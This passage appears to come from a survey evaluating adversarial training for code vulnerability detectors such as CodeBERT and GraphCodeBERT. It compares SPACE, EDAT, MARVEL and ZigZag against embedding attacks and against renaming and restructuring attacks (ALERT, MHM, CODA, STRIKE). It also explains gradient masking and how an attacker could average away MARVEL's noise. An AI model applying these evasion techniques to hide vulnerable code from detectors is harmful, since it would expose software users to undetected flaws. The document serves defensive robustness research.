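Papers on such methods often use "robustness" for three different things: better accuracy on unaltered code, resistance to the embedding-space attack used in training, and resistance to real edits. A detector can improve in one respect and not in the others. The four papers measured the following:

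| Method | Unaltered code | FGSM, BIM or PGD on embeddings | Edited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE | yes | no | yes |
| EDAT | yes | no | no |
| MARVEL | yes | no | yes |
| ZigZag | yes | no | yes |

### Accuracy on unaltered code

On the Devign data, SPACE raised CodeBERT's accuracy from 62.1% to 66.0% and GraphCodeBERT's from 64.1% to 66.1%. Adding random noise to the identifiers instead raised accuracy by 2.5 points for CodeBERT and 1.0 point for GraphCodeBERT, so much of the gain did not depend on the gradient.

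Each figure comes from a single training run. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment, SPACE raised GraphCodeBERT's accuracy by about the same amount (62.2% to 64.2%), but it made almost no difference to CodeBERT's (64.4% to 64.6%) and slightly lowered UniXcoder's (65.7% to 65.3%). The two papers' figures for ordinary CodeBERT differ by 2.3 points, as much as some of the reported gains.

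EDAT's gains are much larger. Chen and colleagues trained models to predict the vulnerability class on BigVul:

| Model | F1 without EDAT | F1 with EDAT |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 59.7% | 72.8% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 62.6% | 73.9% |
| CodeT5 | 64.3% | 74.8% |

EDAT also made the vulnerable line easier to find. With CodeBERT, a developer working down the model's ranking would read 2.8 harmless lines before the first vulnerable one, compared with 6.2 without EDAT.

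It is unclear how much of this comes from adversarial perturbations, because EDAT also penalises differences between predictions before and after the perturbation, and the experiment doesn't include a version with only random noise. The paper reports identical scores for its main settings (ε = 0.02) and this comparison (ε = 0.03), so one of the stated ε values is probably wrong.

Chen and colleagues attribute part of the gain to rare vulnerability types. This is plausible because perturbed copies add variety to the training data where examples are scarce. But they report only averages across types, so common types could account for most of the improvement.

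### Resistance to FGSM and BIM

Training an image classifier against an attack clearly helps it resist that attack, as Mądry and colleagues showed with a PGD-trained digit classifier. Training a vulnerability detector on perturbed embeddings would probably help too, but none of the four papers shows by how much.

To measure whether adversarial training reduces the loss of accuracy, an experimenter would need to run FGSM and BIM on both the ordinary and the adversarially trained detector over a range of ε. The experimenter should also compare the lengths of the two detectors' embedding vectors, since training may reduce the loss merely by enlarging them.

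### How one-step training can mislead

A detector trained only on FGSM examples can learn to defeat FGSM without becoming robust. Training lowers the loss at the one point FGSM computes for each input. It can do this by lowering the loss throughout the permitted range, which is the goal, or by distorting the loss near the original input so that its gradient leads FGSM to a harmless point.

A very small bend is enough. Suppose the score of a vulnerable function depends on one number u, which starts at 0:

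z(u) = 0.3 − 5u + 0.02·sin(1000u), with the angle in radians.

The ripple changes the score by at most 0.02, but it changes the slope at u = 0 from −5 to +15. FGSM moves against the slope, so it lowers u. With ε = 0.1 it moves to u = −0.1, where the score is 0.81 and the detector is more confident than before. A step to u = +0.1 would have given a score of −0.21, and the detector would have missed the flaw.

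BIM with steps of 0.01 also fails. It moves to −0.01, where the slope is negative, then returns to 0, and repeats this until it has used all its steps. Testing the two ends of the range, which requires no gradient, would have succeeded.

Tramèr and colleagues found such irregularities in practice, and Elimadi's model, trained on one-step attacks, failed under a ten-step attack. High accuracy under FGSM is therefore weak evidence that a detector trained on FGSM is robust. A large further drop in accuracy under BIM shows that the training failed, but the irregularities can make BIM less effective too, so a small drop does not prove that the training worked.

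Several results suggest that the gradients are misleading:

- BIM does less damage than FGSM at the same ε, even with steps large enough to use the whole budget. FGSM's long step may land on an error by luck while BIM circles near the start.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one. An attacker with the weights can do everything that one without them can, so the white-box attack must have missed something.
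- Accuracy stays high at very large ε. In the example, FGSM always moves to −ε, so it never succeeds at any budget worth testing.

The second comparison is valid only if both attacks are allowed to make the same changes, so a renaming attack can't be compared with FGSM at a small ε. A fair black-box test would try random perturbations within the same ε, or compute perturbations on an undefended detector and apply them to the adversarially trained one. Transferring perturbations works best if both detectors started from the same model, such as CodeBERT, and their embeddings have stayed close, because otherwise the same 768-number vector may represent different things in each.

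If an attack can change every token and its budget ε is large enough to turn one program's embeddings into another's, no detector should remain accurate. But if the attack can change only identifiers, a detector that relies on operators and library calls could legitimately keep much of its accuracy, even at a very large ε.

### Resistance to edited code

Li, Wu and Zhao attacked GraphCodeBERT with three methods that rename variables: ALERT, a simpler "greedy" version of ALERT, and MHM, which samples new names at random and tends to keep those that worsen the model's predictions.

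| Training | MHM | Greedy | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 71.9% | 77.0% |
| Extra copies of rewritten code | 56.2% | 69.9% | 75.9% |
| Perturbing all tokens | 52.4% | 69.3% | 73.5% |
| SPACE | 44.3% | 61.0% | 65.9% |

These are attack success rates, so lower is better. Perturbing identifiers consistently helped more than perturbing every token, as expected, since the attacks change only names. The protection is still modest. Calculated from the ALERT figures and clean accuracy, accuracy under attack rises from about 15% to 23% with SPACE, which is far worse than guessing.

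The retest by Wang and colleagues was less favourable to SPACE. It included CODA, an attack that changes the structure of the code as well as its names:

| Model | Attack | Ordinary | SPACE | MARVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | ALERT | 58.7% | 61.6% | 30.0% |
| CodeBERT | MHM | 71.1% | 84.9% | 69.9% |
| CodeBERT | CODA | 97.8% | 97.0% | 80.2% |
| GraphCodeBERT | ALERT | 80.6% | 76.0% | 49.3% |
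| GraphCodeBERT | MHM | 87.4% | 84.3% | 68.3% |
| GraphCodeBERT | CODA | 98.5% | 96.5% | 87.6% |
| UniXcoder | ALERT | 63.8% | 63.1% | 44.2% |
| UniXcoder | MHM | 80.2% | 86.6% | 66.5% |
| UniXcoder | CODA | 91.9% | 97.0% | 87.6% |

SPACE still helped GraphCodeBERT, the model in the original test, but by only 2 to 5 points. MARVEL lowered the attack success rate in all nine cases, by 1 to 31 points, but CODA still succeeded at least 80% of the time against every MARVEL detector.

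Part of MARVEL's advantage may come from the random noise it keeps adding to the identifiers of one copy when the finished detector is in use. ALERT and MHM choose names by comparing the detector's scores, so if the noise differs from query to query, it can hide which name works best. An attacker could counter this by averaging the scores from several queries for each name.

An experiment on a different task, identifying a program's author, suggests that much of MARVEL's robustness may depend on its noisy copy. ALERT attacks succeeded against 61.8% of an ordinary GraphCodeBERT model's correct predictions and 28.6% of MARVEL's, but the rate was 50.5% when only the copy with clean inputs made the prediction. This evidence is inconclusive because the noisy copy may also have learned more robust features.

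### Training on rewritten programs

ZigZag has the largest reported gains. It trains two classifiers on top of shared features. One phase trains the classifiers to give different predictions for rewritten programs that at least one of them gets wrong, while keeping both accurate on the originals. The next phase changes the shared features so that the predictions match again. Li and colleagues alternate the phases so that an attack has to fool two quite different classifiers.

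They trained with three of the eight Tigress transformations and tested on all eight, together with the original programs. For SySeVR, the results were:

| Training | Flaws missed | False alarms | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.1% | 19.9% | 35.7% | 2.5 hours |
| Rewritten programs added | about 32% | about 16% | 69.8% | 4.7 hours |
| ZigZag | 19.2% | 8.4% | 81.7% | 11.5 hours |

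Just adding the rewritten programs to the training data therefore provided about three quarters of the gain in F1. ZigZag also worked almost as well on transformations it had not trained on, missing 21% of flaws compared with 18% for the three it had seen. However, the same tool produced all eight transformations, and they probably share stylistic patterns that the detector could learn from any of them. The result is weaker evidence of how ZigZag would handle edits by a person or another program.

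An attacker can also try several transformations and keep one that evades the detector. Li and colleagues tested the ZigZag version of SySeVR on 19 vulnerabilities in real software that the original version had missed after the code was rewritten. The ZigZag version detected all 19 in at least one rewritten form, but it missed 12 of them in another form.

Rath and colleagues retrained ReGVD, a graph-based detector, on vulnerable functions that their own attack had rewritten. The share of flaws the attack could hide fell from 47.5% (19 of 40 functions) to 7.5% (3 of 40). Because the test covered only 40 functions, the 95% interval for the 7.5% figure runs from about 3% to 20%. The researchers also used those same functions to choose the best amount of extra data, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new ones.

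All of the roughly 21,000 added examples were vulnerable, which raised the share of vulnerable code in the training set from a little under half to more than 70%. The detector may therefore have partly learned to flag more code, whether or not it is vulnerable. Attacking safe functions, or measuring the false-positive rate on unaltered ones, would show whether this happened.

### Newer attacks and related tasks

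A defence that stops most attacks by ALERT, an older method, could still fail against STRIKE. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) introduces STRIKE, which uses a language model to restructure the code and then renames its identifiers. Against three ordinarily trained detectors, STRIKE succeeded 98.5% of the time on average, while ALERT's success rates ranged from 50% to 76%.

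Attacks prepared before the retraining are an even weaker test. *Vulnerable Code Search* retrained a code-search model on altered snippets. Two sets of attacks then no longer fooled it, one made with the original model's gradients and the other taken from a different model. An attacker with the new weights could compute new edits, which might succeed.

*Attacking the First-Principle* (2026) studied models that recognise compiled functions and found that adding attack examples to the training data helped only certain designs, among them a graph network called GMN. Recognising compiled functions is a different task from detecting flaws in source code, but the finding is a reason to test each detector separately.

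### What the training costs

Ordinary training needs one forward and backward pass for each weight update. FGM with a clean batch needs two, SPACE needs three, and training on examples made with K steps of BIM needs K + 1.

MARVEL took about four times as long as ordinary training and used twice the memory. In the author-identification task, CodeBERT's training took 3.5 times as long with K = 1, 5.7 times with K = 3 and 8 times with K = 5. MARVEL also takes about four times as long to make each prediction. ZigZag slows prediction much less, raising it from 0.029 to 0.032 seconds per test example.

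*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) considers adversarial training impractical for large models such as StarCoder and CodeLlama because it requires a lot of computation and access to all the weights. The paper proposes a defence that needs no retraining.

Adversarial training has a smaller and less consistent effect on accuracy on unaltered programs. On vulnerability detection, MARVEL lowered it by 1.2 points for CodeBERT and 0.4 for UniXcoder but raised it by 0.5 for GraphCodeBERT. ZigZag raised SySeVR's F1 score on unaltered programs from 88.1% to 92.0% but lowered the token-based LSTM's from 88.2% to 85.5%. The LSTM gained protection against rewritten programs but missed 16.5% of the flaws in unaltered ones, up from 12.0% before the training.
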